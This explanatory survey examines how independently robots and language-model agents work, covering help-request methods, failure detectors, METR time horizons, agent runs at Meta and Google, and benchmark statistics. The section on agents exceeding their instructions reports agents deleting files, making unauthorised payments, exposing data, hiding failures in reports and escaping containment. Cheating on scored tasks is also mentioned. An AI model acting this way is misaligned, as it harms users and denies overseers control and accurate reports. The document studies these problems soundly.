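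A robot that practises on its own can still need a person's help when it falls. *SHOES* (2026) adapts legged robots to footwear, using software that keeps the robot inside a set area while it practises. If the robot falls, training stops until an operator stands it up again. The researchers therefore don't consider the method practical yet for shoes that cause frequent falls, even though robots most need to adapt to those shoes.

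### Recovering before the attempt is over

Sometimes an agent only needs to notice that an action went wrong and choose a better next one, as the robot with two keys does, without learning anything lasting. LocoFormer did this with a wheeled robot, which started to walk when researchers locked its wheels and went back to rolling when they unlocked them.

Tasks with many steps need a way to tell whether an action still serves the plan. In Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAPA*, a language model divides a household or game task into subgoals. The agent then:

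1. considers the actions that its policy rates highest;
2. compares each one with the current subgoal, and accepts only those that match it closely enough;
3. relaxes the standard and tries again if none passes;
4. falls back on the policy's first choice if every retry fails.

ReCAPA checks candidate actions against the task as a whole. It raised success rates by 5.65% to 9% on three simulated benchmarks. It chooses only among actions that the policy already proposes, so it can't add a recovery movement that the policy lacks. A language model sets the subgoals, and if it sets the wrong one, the check may favour the wrong actions.

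Zeng and colleagues also measure whether mistakes lead to further mistakes. If e is 1 for a wrong step and 0 for a correct one, their error propagation rate after k steps is

$$\text{EPR}_k=P(e_{t+k}=1\mid e_t=1)-P(e_{t+k}=1\mid e_t=0).$$

A second measure is how fast the risk of another error falls after an agent makes one. If the chance of another error is 40% after one step, 20% after two and 10% after three, the risk halves at each step and the measure is ln 2, or about 0.69.

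These measures can reveal differences between agents with the same final success rate, but they don't prove that one error caused another. Suppose half the scenes are hard, with a 50% chance of error at every step, and half are easy, with a 10% chance. Even if no error causes another, the propagation rate across all scenes is 0.19, because a scene with an early error is more likely to be hard.

None of this helps if the first wrong key jams the lock.

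### Deciding when to ask for help

When mistakes are hard to undo, asking first may be better than any of these methods. Suppose that a jammed lock costs 10 and a call to the owner costs 1. A robot whose best key works with probability p should call if

$$10(1-p)>1,$$

which means whenever p is below 0.9. At the 60% door, it should call. But this rule works only if the robot's 60% really means 60%, and neural networks are often overconfident.

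Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past cases, without assuming that the network's confidence is accurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots in a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes several next actions and gives each a confidence. If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, both may be plausible.

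People first label the correct action in a set of example situations. For each example, the software calculates a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action, so a high score means the model did badly. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the robot considers every action with a confidence of at least 0.25. If only one action qualifies, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person for help.

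With confidences of 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, the robot asks. With 0.90 and 0.06, it acts. The threshold works because a new situation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking of scores. The chance that its score is among the lowest 90 is therefore 90%, so

$$P(\text{the correct action qualifies})\ge 0.9.$$

This guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, and it covers only the choice of action, not whether the robot then drops the bowl. It doesn't limit how often the robot asks, so a poor model may meet the guarantee by asking almost every time. It is also an average over situations, so it weakens under distribution shift. Suppose that the correct action qualifies in 99% of easy situations and 54% of hard ones. If 80% of situations are easy, the average is 90%. If the robot moves to a home where 80%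 are hard, the average falls to 63%, even though the threshold is the same.

Restoring the guarantee takes more human work, because people must label examples from the new home. If an agent updates its own weights, its old examples also no longer reflect its confidence, because they describe a policy it has stopped using.

KnowNo asks for help before the robot acts, while failure detectors monitor the robot as it acts and can stop it or call for help. SAFE, by Gu and colleagues (2025), uses the internal activity of a vision-language-action model to estimate how likely the attempt is to fail. Gu and colleagues trained it on successful and failed attempts at some tasks and tested it on others, in simulation and on real robots. FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues (2025), works with robot policies trained by imitation. It needs only successful attempts for training, and looks for signs that the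 current attempt is unlike them.

Both use conformal prediction to set their alarm thresholds. A threshold based on successful attempts can limit how often the detector interrupts a success, but it does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch. On a reliable robot, even a fairly good detector mostly raises false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. If the robot fails in 20 of 1,000 attempts, the detector raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. A new camera angle or a heavier object could make ordinary successes look unusual and add to the false alarms.

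Goal misgeneralisation may be harder to catch, because the agent can be confident throughout. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin does so smoothly, and may never be uncertain enough about its next move to request help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that other approaches may be necessary when no level available before deployment separates the intended goal from the wrong one. They point to work on agents that accept a penalty to consult an expert in unfamiliar situations. Such an agent would have to recognise that a coin in the middle of the level is unusual, even though it already knows how to run past it.

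## How far do language-model agents work without being steered?

A language-model agent can ask for help in plain words, and its user can tell it in advance when to ask. It mostly works on files and programs, where mistakes are often easier to undo than physical ones such as jamming a lock. These conditions make it easier to leave an agent alone. On tasks that software can grade, the best public agents now succeed about half the time at jobs that take a skilled person 27 hours. Yet at Google DeepMind, which builds some of these agents, people were still involved in most code changes.

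### What stops at release, and what takes over

Developers usually train these agents in stages, starting with a model that has learned to predict text. They first train it to imitate examples of good work, then train it on people's preferences between answers. Finally, the model practises on tasks whose outcomes software can check, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests.

After release, the examples and preferences used in training no longer change the model while it works, since its weights normally stay fixed during a job. The developer may train a later version on records of how people used this one, but that doesn't help the agent already at work. A user can still tell the agent to leave a certain file alone, but that correction has an effect only while it remains in the text the model receives.

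Many users now try to avoid giving such corrections one by one. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, describes what they write instead, which he calls a loop specification:

- a trigger that starts the work, such as a schedule or a new request to change the code
- a goal, preferably one that a program can check
- a check on each result
- a rule for stopping, which separates success from being stuck or out of budget
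- a memory in files on disk, because the model forgets between runs

The check replaces the trainer's ratings. Macedo classified fifty published loop specifications by the kind of check they mainly used. Twenty-five used an exact test, ten a fixed rule about the output, three slower evidence such as a trial deployment, eleven another model's opinion, and one a person's approval. He didn't run the loops, so the counts show what people are trying to automate, not how well it works. An agent can also pass a test without doing what the user wanted, just as a proxy reward can keep rising after the true reward has begun to fall.

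### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how hard a task an agent can finish by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed.
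2. It runs the agent six times on each task, and software scores the results.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got the score by cheating, and correct them.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

In its simplest form, the curve for a task that takes people a time t is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

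METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months, or a little more than threefold growth in a year.

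The 27 hours are human working time, not the agent's running time. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people in the comparison were new to each task. Someone who already knew the project, such as the colleague whose work the agent would take over, might need much less time.

The exact number is less certain than the trend. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November update added longer tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation,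 but an error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the 26 AI systems he studied, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to go from completing 3-minute tasks to completing 30-minute tasks than to go from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases in length.

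### What a 50% success rate leaves out

Few people would leave an agent alone with work that it gets wrong half the time. To see what the horizon implies for safer success rates, suppose that the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of a task. The chance of finishing is then

$$P(t)=2^{-t/h},$$

so the longest task that the agent finishes with probability p is

$$t=h\,\log_2(1/p).$$

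With h = 27 hours, this gives 8.7 hours at 80% and only 23 minutes at 99%.

Actual success seems to fall off faster. When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's time horizons for the model as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. METR's curve matches both figures when its steepness, β, is about 0.81. The last column of the table applies the same steepness to a 27-hour horizon.

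| Success rate | With a constant failure rate | With GPT-5's steepness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

The last column is an extrapolation, and newer models may have a different curve. The 99% row is the least certain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. On the same curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow along a similar trend.

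The constant-rate calculation also misrepresents how agents fail, because their failures are concentrated on particular tasks. METR ran each task six times. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every task near the horizon had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would end the same way only about 3% of the time. Trying again wouldn't help on the tasks the agent consistently fails, but a user who has learned which tasks it does reliably can leave it alone with those and do much better than 50%.

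### Work that software can't mark

METR's horizon tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, which most jobs lack. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when software scored it.

The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, METR (2026) reported a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but thought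 it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

The result is similar for office work. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

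One likely reason is how the agents are trained. Practicing on tasks with checkable outcomes works well for code and mathematics, but it is harder to arrange for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

### How much steering people still do

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on that model, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An agent can evidently write most of a program's code while people still decide what the program should do.

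In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that could, under human direction, do the work of a "research intern", including well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how agents performed in OpenAI researchers' own work. Udinmwen (2026) gives the main results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models efficiently.

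On these figures, OpenAI's agents succeed half the time by themselves on tasks roughly two to four hours long, not 27. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap at 80% success. Using the companies' data, he calculates that the 26.7-hour horizon he extrapolated from Epoch's index is 133 times OpenAI's real figure and 177 times Google's. Those real figures are therefore about 12 minutes of human work for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

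Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's 27 hours is for a 50% success rate. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does for GPT-5, the figure at 80% is 4.9 hours, still about 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam also considers the objection that some real requests are impossible, which could matter a good deal at high success rates. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it might manage that only on very short ones. Most of METR's tasks, by contrast, are known to be possible, because their human times come from at least one person finishing them.

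Even so, Naam is probably right that a benchmark horizon badly overstates the length of everyday tasks people can hand over. The company figures are also poor measures of ability. A person may steer because the agent was failing, because company rules require it, or because they changed their mind about what they wanted. Google's 88% includes all of these cases, and the other 12% could be mostly small changes.

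The share of work that needs help can also rise while agents improve, because people give better agents harder jobs. Suppose an agent finishes 90% of one-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks without help, and half its tasks are of each length. It finishes 60% overall. A better version finishes 95% and 45%, but four-fifths of its tasks are now eight-hour ones, so it finishes 55% overall. OpenAI reports that its researchers are giving agents increasingly complex tasks.

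The number of times people interrupt an agent is also an unreliable measure of how well it works on its own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that people who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. An agent that is rarely interrupted may be doing good work, or its supervisor may have stopped reading. If a developer then trains the next model on approvals given without attention, the training treats unchecked actions as good ones. Expert Intervention Learning would make the same mistake with a robot if nobody were watching it.

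### A month of experiments at Meta

A detailed account from Meta shows what remains for people to do when an agent really does run for weeks. Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, built a system to improve the model that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap a search bar. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, aimed to reduce a weighted prediction error:

$$L=0.3\,L_{\text{click}}+0.7\,L_{\text{downstream}}.$$

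The first term measures how well the ranking model predicts clicks, and the second how well it predicts what people do afterwards. In each round, the agent looked for ideas in the company's code and in published research, chose about seven changes, wrote the code for each, and trained all the versions in parallel. It also trained an extra run, called a variance probe, to measure how much results vary by chance. A typical run took three and a half hours. The system kept any change that beat that round's probe by at least 0.0005.

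Over 31 days the agent tested 1,097 changes and accepted 325, without needing anyone's approval. Another 2,798 attempts failed or had to start again, nearly all because of temporary faults in the computing system, and software resubmitted such jobs automatically. A robot fleet would have needed people to do much of that work.

The agent was less good at noticing when a line of research was no longer worth pursuing. An earlier version tried eight changes to the optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights, and all eight failed before an engineer redirected it towards the model's structure. Eight failures in a row are weak evidence on their own, since that version's success rate on the same ranking model was only 15.6%, and at that rate eight attempts would all fail about a quarter of the time. But a person can also consider what else there is to try, while the agent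 kept returning to the same category. Li and colleagues later added a list of what hadn't worked, which they report reduces this tendency but doesn't prevent it.

They describe four ways in which engineers stepped in while developing the two versions:

- They suggested specific ideas when progress stalled.
- They added failed directions to the list of things to avoid.
- They changed the objective after finding that the old one rewarded predictions that were trivially easy.
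- They tightened limits on training so that the resulting models would be usable in practice.

Of these, the change of objective is the hardest to imagine the agent making. It saw only results from the old measure, so a change that exploited the easy predictions looked like success. The engineers could tell that it wasn't because they could compare the scores with what happened when people used the search bar.

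All four kinds of intervention took effect in the next round without pausing the agent. In a log of interruptions, the agent would therefore have appeared to run undisturbed, even when engineers had just replaced its goal.

The 325 accepted changes may not all be real improvements. Li and colleagues set the acceptance threshold of 0.0005 at the average difference between past probe runs. If that is the average size of the gap between two identical runs, and the gaps follow a bell curve, a change with no effect would pass about 21% of the time. The agent's acceptance rate was 29.6%. If all the accepted changes had been real improvements and their effects had added up, the error would have fallen by at least 0.16, but it fell by 0.022. Li and colleagues treat the acceptances as steps in a search, not as 325 discoveries.

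The better evidence comes from a test that people ran on real users. The final model raised the number of searches by 0.23%, with a margin of error of 0.15 points. Several of the changes were ideas the team had never tried. The new model also made the page appear more slowly. The agent's objective didn't include speed, so the agent had no reason to consider the delay, and people decided that the gain was worth it.

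### Eleven hours overnight

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a shorter run with no steering. Google's engineers left an agent for 11 hours to find and fix slow code in the company's toolkit for building agents. The task is demanding because the cause of a slowdown is often in a different file from the symptom. The toolkit has nearly 17,000 tests that an agent can use to check its work.

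In the morning, the engineers reviewed the agent's six proposed improvements and accepted two. Those two cut the preparation time for long sessions by about 40% and made the software load 21% faster. But if the agent had been free to install its own changes, the toolkit would also have received the four that its maintainers rejected. Google publicised this single run for the launch of its own model, so two out of six is not a reliable success rate.

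Neither the Meta campaign nor the Google run required the agent to deal directly with an environment that reacts to its actions. Code mostly stays as the agent left it. Meta's users might change their habits in response to a new ranking, but the agent never saw that response. A shop would be harder for an agent to run alone, because suppliers can change their prices and customers can go elsewhere while the agent is still relying on the previous day's notes.

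### When agents go further than their instructions

An agent that exceeds its instructions can do harm even when it completes its task. Mitchell and colleagues cite cases and studies of agents that deleted files without telling anyone, made unauthorised payments, or exposed private data. They also point out that an agent's report may conceal a failure, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether to check its work.

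METR's reviewers correct the scores of runs in which the agent cheated, but a time horizon doesn't measure whether an agent stays within its instructions. An agent that can finish very long tasks may still be poorly suited to unsupervised work.

There are also less detailed reports of larger incidents. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), again summarising MIT Technology Review, mentions revelations during the summer of 2026 that groups of agents from leading firms had escaped containment and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the firms' knowledge. The summary doesn't say how many incidents there were or what instructions the agents had, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. It suggests that some agents went unsteered for longer than anyone had intended.

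## How can a claim of independent action be tested?

A report of an agent's success may leave out help that people gave it. Or the agent may have acted alone, but only in conditions close to those it practised in. Open reporting addresses the problem of hidden help. To find out how far an agent's ability extends, researchers need controlled comparisons, altered tests and many trials.

### Help that reports leave out

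Most people see robots in videos, which seldom explain who was in control. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a small news site, checked ten videos by robot makers in October 2026. In three, all from the company Figure, the maker stated that the robot was acting autonomously. One was partly labelled, five didn't indicate who was in control, and the site couldn't check the last. Even when a video is labelled, the label is only the maker's own claim. In August, China Daily's *Hands off! Do robots do it all by themselves?* (2026) introduced robots that work "without human intervention", but the accompanying text didn't say how many times they tried or succeeded.

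Some robot demonstrations are faked. *Pokazali "robota" przyszłości. Bardzo szybko musieli się tłumaczyć* (2026), a Polish article from Spider's Web, describes a "robot" that was a person in a full-body elastane suit, and whose makers soon had to explain themselves. Showing only the successful attempts is probably a more common problem, and it can mislead viewers even when the robot is acting on its own. If a robot succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the crew films ten, there is an 89% chance of recording at least one success.

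Choosing which attempts to count can also distort a published success rate. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts and fails in 12, and operators stop the other 8 because of equipment trouble. The success rate is 80% if the researchers count those 8 as failures and 87% if they discard them. This choice matters in large experiments, where faults can be frequent. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, local faults occurred every 22 minutes on average during the 96-robot run.

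The measured success rate also depends on where the object starts. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time when the object is in the middle of the table and 40% of the time when it is near the edge, a test that starts the object in the middle nine times out of ten gives a success rate of about 90%. An even split gives about 68%. A person who resets the scene between attempts can unintentionally raise the rate by putting the object back where it is easy to reach.

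### Remote helpers for driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of human help that the public can't see. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office in March 2026, describes what seven US companies told the office about the staff who assist their cars remotely. All seven use such staff, and all refused to disclose how often the cars need them.

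The companies dispute that remote staff drive the cars. In The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo says that its staff "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". They answer questions and offer advice, and only a US-based emergency team could move a stopped car. Tesla, by contrast, told the senator that its staff can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Every company said that its software would ignore dangerous advice.

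An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026 casts doubt on that assurance. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, without a crash. Markey's office raised the possibility of a slow connection or an agent without a US driver's licence, since half of Waymo's remote staff work abroad. But this agent was in Michigan, so employing only domestic staff wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

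Knowing the number of staff isn't enough to work out how much help the cars get. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty at any time. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, which opened an inquiry by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimated that about 2,000 cars used the driving system in question. The agents could therefore attend to at most 3.5% of the cars at once, but if each answer took ten seconds, they could answer 25,200 questions an hour, or more than 12 per car. The true rate could be anywhere between zero and that figure, and only the companies know it.

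### Five training runs that separate the explanations

Even with no hidden help, an agent's success after its trainer leaves has several possible explanations. The trainer may have taught it everything it needed, it may have improved through ordinary practice, or a learned model of the trainer may have gone on guiding it. Luo and colleagues define each kind of claim about self-improving robots by the comparison that would establish it. The same approach works here, with five versions of the experiment:

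- **No guidance.** The agent learns only from the environment reward, from start to finish.
- **Guidance, then a frozen policy.** The trainer leaves and the agent stops learning.
- **Guidance, then environment reward only.** The agent keeps practising, with no substitute for the trainer.
- **Guidance, then a learned reward model.** The model's predicted ratings are added to the environment reward.
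- **Guidance that never stops.** The trainer stays until the end.

The four guided versions should continue from the same saved agents, so that none begins the later phase with an advantage. The researchers should also save a copy of the unguided agent when the trainers leave the others.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Frozen guided agent against the saved unguided agent | What guidance taught the agent |
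| Guidance then environment reward, against no guidance | How much of the head start survives later practice |
| Guidance then environment reward, against the frozen policy | What practice on the task's own score adds |
| Learned reward model against environment reward only | What the model of the trainer adds |
| Continuing guidance against the learned reward model | What the agent loses when a model replaces the person |

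Suppose the final success rates are 50% with no guidance, 55% for the frozen policy, 70% with environment reward only, 68% with a learned reward model and 80% with continuing guidance. Someone who ran only the no-guidance, frozen-policy and learned-model versions would find the learned model ahead by at least 13 points and might credit it with the improvement. The version with environment reward only shows that the agent would have done about as well without the learned model. GUIDE's experiments don't include that version.

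All five agents must take the same final tests, with the trainer silent even for the agent whose guidance never stopped. Otherwise the last comparison would mix what that agent had learned with the help it was getting during the test. The agents should also be tested at several points in the later phase, because Knox and colleagues saw performance collapse and then recover after trainers left.

The differences may be small compared with chance variation. With 100 tests of each agent and success rates near 70%, the margin of error on a difference is about 13 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points would require about 1,250 tests of each agent. The tests must also cover agents from many trainers, because testing one person's agent a thousand times provides almost no evidence about whether the method works for other people.

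On a real robot, "environment reward only" may still involve a person judging whether each attempt succeeded. If so, the comparison measures what a reward model adds to those human judgements, and the researchers should count the hours spent making them.

### What happened when researchers altered a familiar test

These comparisons can explain why an agent succeeds in one set of conditions. To learn whether it also succeeds in others, researchers have to change the conditions.

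Many robot policies score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, after training on 50 human demonstrations per task. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the tests use the same tasks, objects and instructions as the training, with only tiny differences in where the objects start. Its own tests alter the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings.

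Changes in appearance and wording usually had little effect on success, but moving objects or changing the task often reduced it to zero. One policy, told to pick up the salad dressing, grasped a can of alphabet soup that the researchers had put in its place. When they removed the target and left nothing there, the policy closed its gripper on empty air. It also made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

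In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies under seven other kinds of change. The table gives success rates for two of the policies.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
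| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% |

The OpenVLA-OFT policy did fairly well with reworded instructions because it was hardly using the words. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. Its success rate dropped nearly to zero when they asked for a different object in the same scene. Performing well after a change is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless a test also shows that the agent changes its behavior when it should.

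An average score can hide a policy's failure on tests that require new movements. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports that the older policy OpenVLA scores 52% overall on LIBERO-PRO but solves none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks. Its points come from tests where the movements it learned in training still work.

### Errors in the altered tests

The altered tests also have faults. Singh and Kanjilal found that LIBERO-PRO's software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. In the usual set-up, the software therefore gives the robot the old instruction but scores it on the new task, so a robot that followed its instruction exactly would fail.

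They couldn't establish which published scores this affected, but they cite an independent re-run of π0.5, a well-known policy from Physical Intelligence. Its success on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26% once it received the right instruction, which is still poor but not a total failure. Some tests of large displacements were also impossible, because the 35-centimetre shift set in the files for one direction put the target out of the arm's reach from the start in five of ten tasks.

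The error carries over into later comparisons. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to control a robot arm by reasoning about each movement. It succeeded in 57.4% of changed tasks. They compare this with 0.75% for π0.5, a figure they took from Zhou and colleagues' results. Compared with 26%, the improvement would be about twofold instead of more than seventyfold.

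### How newer systems do

Newer systems have made uneven progress. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) and RageVLA both do far better than π0.5 with moved objects and changed tasks. The policy in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) succeeds in 98.4% of the unaltered tasks but does about as badly as the older systems on the altered ones.

| System | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, published scores | 21% | 1%, or 26% with the right instruction |
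| *An Action Is Worth One Patch* | 9% | 5% |
| *Video Prediction Policy 2* | 42% | 48% |
| RageVLA, from Singh and Kanjilal | 59% | 52% |

Singh and Kanjilal trained a fairly small model on about 130,000 new demonstrations, which they made by rearranging existing ones so that the objects were in random places. They also gave the model an explicit list of the objects and their positions. To check that it used the list, they gave each object another object's position in the list and left the camera images unchanged. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This drop is more informative than a high score, because a robot replaying memorised movements would have succeeded as often as before.

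Language models that write a separate control program for each task do better still in some tests. *SCOPE* (2026) reports success rates of 92 to 100% for such programs on ten pick-and-place tasks with moved objects. The model first debugs each program on practice layouts, which Singh and Kanjilal report takes about an hour and costs $12 to $18 per task for the most successful models. The finished program can fairly be called autonomous, but it would be unfair to compare it with a policy that had no practice on the task.

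*RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy with a success rate of 96.75% on the original tasks and 80.0% on the 10,030 altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus. Both remain weak when the camera moves, with success rates of 65.7% for *RoboSeed* and 60.9% for *ΔWAM*.

Most of these tests set up the change before the robot starts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds 20 kinds of change that happen partway through, such as an object that moves or a camera that fails. Across 17 policies, these changes reduced success by an average of 26.5 percentage points. FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 on the original tasks (97.8% to 93.3%) but less often with the changes (70.1% to 73.8%).

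A policy that copes with a change made before a run may not cope with the same change made during it. One policy succeeded 56.7% of the time when the researchers moved the target container before the start, and 29.2% when they moved it during the run. The researchers reviewed every altered task six times to remove impossible ones, which addresses one of the complaints about LIBERO-PRO. However, they tested the policies on only eight underlying tasks.

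Other new benchmarks test conditions that these leave out. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) changes the hardware set-up, including table height and how often the controller sends commands. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures each policy's drop in performance relative to its own score in normal conditions, so a generally strong policy is not mistaken for a robust one.

### Tests by people who didn't build the robot

Developers ran most of these tests on their own systems, often in simulation, and copied their rivals' scores from earlier papers. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) designed *RoboArena* to avoid both problems. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of real robot arm. Each chose a task and a scene, ran two policies without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. More than 600 of these comparisons produced a ranking of seven policies.

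Developers cannot tune a policy to a test that outside evaluators have not yet devised, and hiding the policies' names from evaluators prevents favouritism. Many evaluators in different buildings also produce more varied scenes than one laboratory would. But a ranking shows only which policy is better. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time can rank above one that succeeds 10% of the time, though neither is reliable enough to run unsupervised. Anyone deciding whether to run a policy unsupervised also needs its success rate.

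### How many trials are enough?

The fleet's best-known result, 98.3% on packaging a phone, comes from 118 successes in 120 trials. The usual shortcut for a margin of error gives 96.0% to 100.6%, which can't be right. The Wilson interval works better for rates near 100%. For an observed rate p̂ in n trials, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

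where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 118 in 120, this is 94.1% to 99.5%. The failure rate could plausibly be as low as 1 in 200 or as high as 1 in 17.

That range makes a large difference to anyone who leaves the robot running. If each task succeeds independently at the observed rate of 118/120, the chance of 40 successes in a row is

$$\left(\frac{118}{120}\right)^{40}\approx 0.51.$$

The chance that the robot will finish a shift of 40 boxes without a failure is 9% at the lower end of the interval and 83% at the upper end, so a buyer can't tell from the experiment whether it usually will.

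Smaller experiments give less precise estimates of success rates. Tang and colleagues' model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials (60%) on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled in training, while the untrained version succeeded in none. The improvement is clear, but the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate runs from 42% to 75%.

Showing that failures are very rare takes many more trials. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

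$$0.999^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\approx 3{,}000.$$

Packaging a phone takes two to three minutes, so 3,000 trials would occupy one robot for about 125 hours, not counting resets. If the robot fails once, the number of trials required rises to about 4,700. Even a robot with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the maximum allowed, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

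All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, which they seldom are. The 120 phone-packaging trials used two robots, 60 trials on each. If one of them had a slightly loose camera, all 60 of its trials would suffer. Statisticians allow for this by converting the trials into a smaller number of independent ones,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where m is the number of trials that share a robot and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Nobody has published ρ for these robots. If it were only 0.05, the 120 trials would be worth about 30, and the interval would widen to between 86% and 99.8%. More trials on the same two machines would help little. Ten trials on each of 12 robots would be worth about 83 independent ones.

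Trials that share a scene have the same effect. Tang and colleagues tried 15 situations twice each, so their 30 trials provide less evidence about new situations than trials in 30 different situations would have.

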